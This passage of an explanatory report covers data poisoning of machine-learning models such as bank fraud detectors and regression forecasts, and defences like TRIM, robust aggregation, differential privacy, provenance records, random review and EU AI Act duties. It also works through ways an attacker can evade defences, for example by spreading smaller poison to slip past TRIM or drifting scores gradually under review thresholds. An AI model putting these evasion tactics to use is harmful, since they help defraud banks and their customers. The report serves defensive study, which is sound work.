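Old models also have no training examples of new frauds. If a type of fraud first appeared three months ago, only three of the 24 models have been trained on it. Adding older data can also make a model worse. In the headline tests, a model trained on the latest month recognised 59% of world news stories, while one trained on the latest 12 months recognised 26%.

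### Discarding the records that fit worst

A forecast has no majority, so an operator might instead ignore the records that the model finds hardest to explain. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, developed a method called TRIM for linear regression. The operator assumes that *p* of the *N* training records are poisoned, and then

1. fits the model to *N* − *p* records chosen at random;
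2. calculates its error on every record and keeps the *N* − *p* records with the smallest errors;
3. fits the model to those records and repeats the second step until the total error stops falling.

In the earlier stock example, 22 false sales figures of 200 units pushed a forecast from 100 to just past 130. The poisoned model misses those figures by almost 70 units, while its typical error is about 20. TRIM would remove most of the false figures in the first round. The forecast would then fall, making the remaining false figures stand out more, and the next round would remove them too.

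The attacker could respond with 75 false figures of 150 units. These also raise the forecast to 130, but each is only 20 units above it. TRIM would delete 75 genuine records with larger errors and keep all the poison.

Jagielski and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Suppose there are 20 poisoned records for every 100 clean ones. On at least 80 of those 100 clean records, the best trimmed model's average squared error is at most 1.25 times the loss of a model trained on clean data alone. The proof doesn't cover the rest, which could include the product the attacker cares about. The limit also applies only to the best trimmed model, which TRIM may not find.

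The researchers tested TRIM on loan interest rates, doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and house prices, with poisoning rates of 4% to 20%. In all three cases, it kept the average squared error within 1% of the clean model's. Without a defence, the worst attack multiplied that error by more than 150. The attacks did less harm on the loan data, where a linear model fitted poorly even before the attack. In the warfarin test, which is the source of the warfarin figures in Hershkovitz's memorandum, 8% poison with no defence changed the doses of half the patients by about 75%.

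All the attacks were meant to increase errors everywhere, and the researchers left attacks on chosen cases to later work. They also gave TRIM the number of poisoned records, which a real operator wouldn't know.

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, showed that TRIM depends heavily on an accurate estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. If the estimate is too low, poison stays in the data, and if it is too high, TRIM throws away useful records. Their version, iTrim, searches for a suitable estimate, and they report that it worked better than TRIM across 26 datasets.

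They also poisoned 2% of the warfarin data, about what each of its 59 contributors supplied on average. In the median model, the number of patients with an acceptable dose fell by 21%. The poison hardly affected Huber regression, an older method that gives large errors less weight. In the tests by Jagielski and colleagues, however, Huber regression sometimes did worse than no defence. The two teams used different attacks, so a defence's success against one attack is weak evidence that it will work against another.

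*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) presents an attack that causes larger errors with the same share of poison, and a rival defence called Proda. According to the paper, TRIM's running time could grow exponentially in the worst case, though TRIM finished within a few dozen rounds in its original experiments.

### Joint training and added noise

When several lenders train a model together, a server usually averages their updates. Robust aggregation replaces the average with something that extreme values affect less, such as the median. Suppose six honest lenders want to change a weight by −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and three dishonest ones each send −2. The average is −0.7, but the median is −0.2. Without the dishonest lenders, both would be −0.05.

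The median limits the attack but doesn't eliminate it, and small shifts in every round can add up. The method assumes that most participants are honest and that their data are similar. If one honest lender serves farmers and the others serve students, the server may treat the farmers' lender as an attacker and ignore it.

Differential privacy was designed to stop a model from revealing whether any one person's record was in its training data. The trainer caps the influence of each record and adds random noise, so a single record can hardly change the result. If training with a privacy setting of *ε* produces some outcome with probability *P* on clean data, then after an attacker adds *k* records, the probability is at most

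*P* × e^(*kε*).

Suppose *ε* is 0.1 and a model trained on clean data would approve a planned fraud in 1% of training runs. Ten poisoned records can raise that probability to at most 2.7%. With 50, the formula gives 148%, which is no guarantee. A smaller *ε* gives more protection but needs more noise, which makes the model less accurate and is likely to obscure rare patterns, such as fraud, before common ones. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) therefore describes the protection as limited to some poisoning settings. The formula also counts records, so a fraudster with 50 transfers counts 50 times unless the trainer caps each customer's influence.

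### Controls around the model

Cinà and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures: restricting who can change training data, monitoring the system, and logging who changed what. They also suggest collecting data at varying times and places, so that an attacker can't predict which records the operator will use. They give no test results for these measures, and researchers have seldom measured how well any operational control limits poisoning. One exception is Paladini and colleagues' simulation of training on artificial frauds.

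Records of where training data came from make it possible to clean up after poisoning, though they don't prevent it. For each training record, a bank can store the account it came from, who set the label and when anyone changed it. When the bank catches a fraudster, it can find every transfer that person contributed and retrain the model without those transfers.

**Delayed labels.** The bank could add confirmed frauds to the training data at once but wait 30 days before accepting a transfer as genuine. In the card data described earlier, that would have been long enough to discover most frauds. However, the training data from the last 30 days would then contain only frauds. If the bank had just launched an app, the model might learn that transfers from it are fraudulent. Waiting also doesn't help against a fraudster whose transfers are all genuine until the last one.

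Before replacing a model, the bank can run the old and new versions on the same past transfers and look for small groups whose decisions have changed. In the first leaf example, nine poisoned records lowered overall accuracy by only 0.008 percentage points but cut the share of transfers blocked in that leaf from 100% to zero. Such changes can also have innocent causes. If the bank tracks 10,000 groups and 2% of them change noticeably at each retraining, someone has to investigate 200 groups each time. The comparison would also miss a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the past transfers.

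The bank should also compare the new model with a much older one. If it compares each model only with the previous one and investigates only when a score falls by more than 0.05, an attacker could avoid investigation by lowering a fraud's score from 0.93 to 0.885, 0.84 and then 0.795 over three retrainings. The final score would be below a threshold of 0.80.

A related method trains a model with and without a record and rejects the record if it makes the model worse. This suits spam filters, where one message full of dictionary words can do noticeable harm. Jagielski and colleagues found the method unreliable for regression, where each poisoned record has only a small effect. Using it on the house prices increased one model's error by 18%.

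**Random review of approved cases.** Investigators normally look at transfers that the model has flagged, so a poisoned model also decides what they see. Reviewing a random sample of approved transfers avoids this. If the bank reviews a share *r* of them, the chance of including at least one of *m* frauds is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*m*.

If 1% of transactions are reviewed at random, the chance that the review includes at least one fraud is 63% when there are 100 frauds, but only 1% when there is one. Random review is therefore much better at exposing a backdoor that criminals use repeatedly than a targeted attack on one transfer. The reviewer also has to recognise the fraud, which may mean calling the customer.

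A hard limit set outside the model, such as a rule that no account may send more than €500 a week to new recipients, applies whatever the model has learned. Over eight weeks, that rule would cap losses from such payments at €4,000 per account, compared with the average of almost €13,000 in the most profitable of Paladini's simulations where the attacker had limited knowledge. Honest customers who need to pay a new recipient more than the limit, such as a builder, would have to go through an extra check.

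An operator who keeps earlier models can roll back to one from before the attack. If a bank notices in June that poison began to arrive in March, it must return to February's model, which won't recognise frauds that have appeared since. The bank must also remove the poisoned records, or the next retraining will poison the model again. In their work on timestamps, Wang and Feizi describe methods for tracing a successful attack back to the responsible records as a promising direction.

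### Voluntary guidance

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which NIST describes as voluntary guidance, covers data cleaning and robust training, including votes among several models. NIST considers targeted poisoning especially hard to defend against, and for that case it recommends establishing where the data came from and checking that nobody has altered them. It also cautions that differential privacy can reduce accuracy.

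In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with cyber agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They advise organisations to track where data comes from, restrict access to it and use digital signatures to authenticate changes. They also suggest looking for anomalies in the data before training, and combining several models so that poison affects only some of them.

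Signatures would stop an intruder from secretly editing a bank's transfer table, but not a fraudster from poisoning the data with real transfers between their own accounts, because the bank would correctly sign each one as authentic. Like NIST's taxonomy, the joint guidance is advice and doesn't bind private companies.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates legal duties, but mainly for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the poisoning of training data and pretrained components. The article mentions backup plans as a way to achieve robustness, and these could include rollback.

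The EU's AI Act requires a bank to protect its consumer loan model against poisoning, but not its fraud detector. Models that assess the creditworthiness of individuals are on the Act's list of high-risk systems, so Article 15 applies to them, but the same entry exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Other rules still apply to the detector, including the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires financial firms to manage the risks of their computer systems in general.

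Article 15 also requires high-risk systems that keep learning after their release to be built to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The retraining loop that Paladini and colleagues studied resembles this problem, but the requirement doesn't apply to it because it occurs in the kind of system that the exception covers.

The high-risk list includes both pricing models for life and health insurance and the safety components that manage road traffic. It doesn't include pricing models for vehicle insurance or a retailer's stock forecasts.

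The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Until December 2027, a lender in the EU therefore has no duty under Article 15 to protect its credit model against poisoning. Even then, the article doesn't set a poisoning rate that a model must withstand or require a particular defence, such as voting or trimming.
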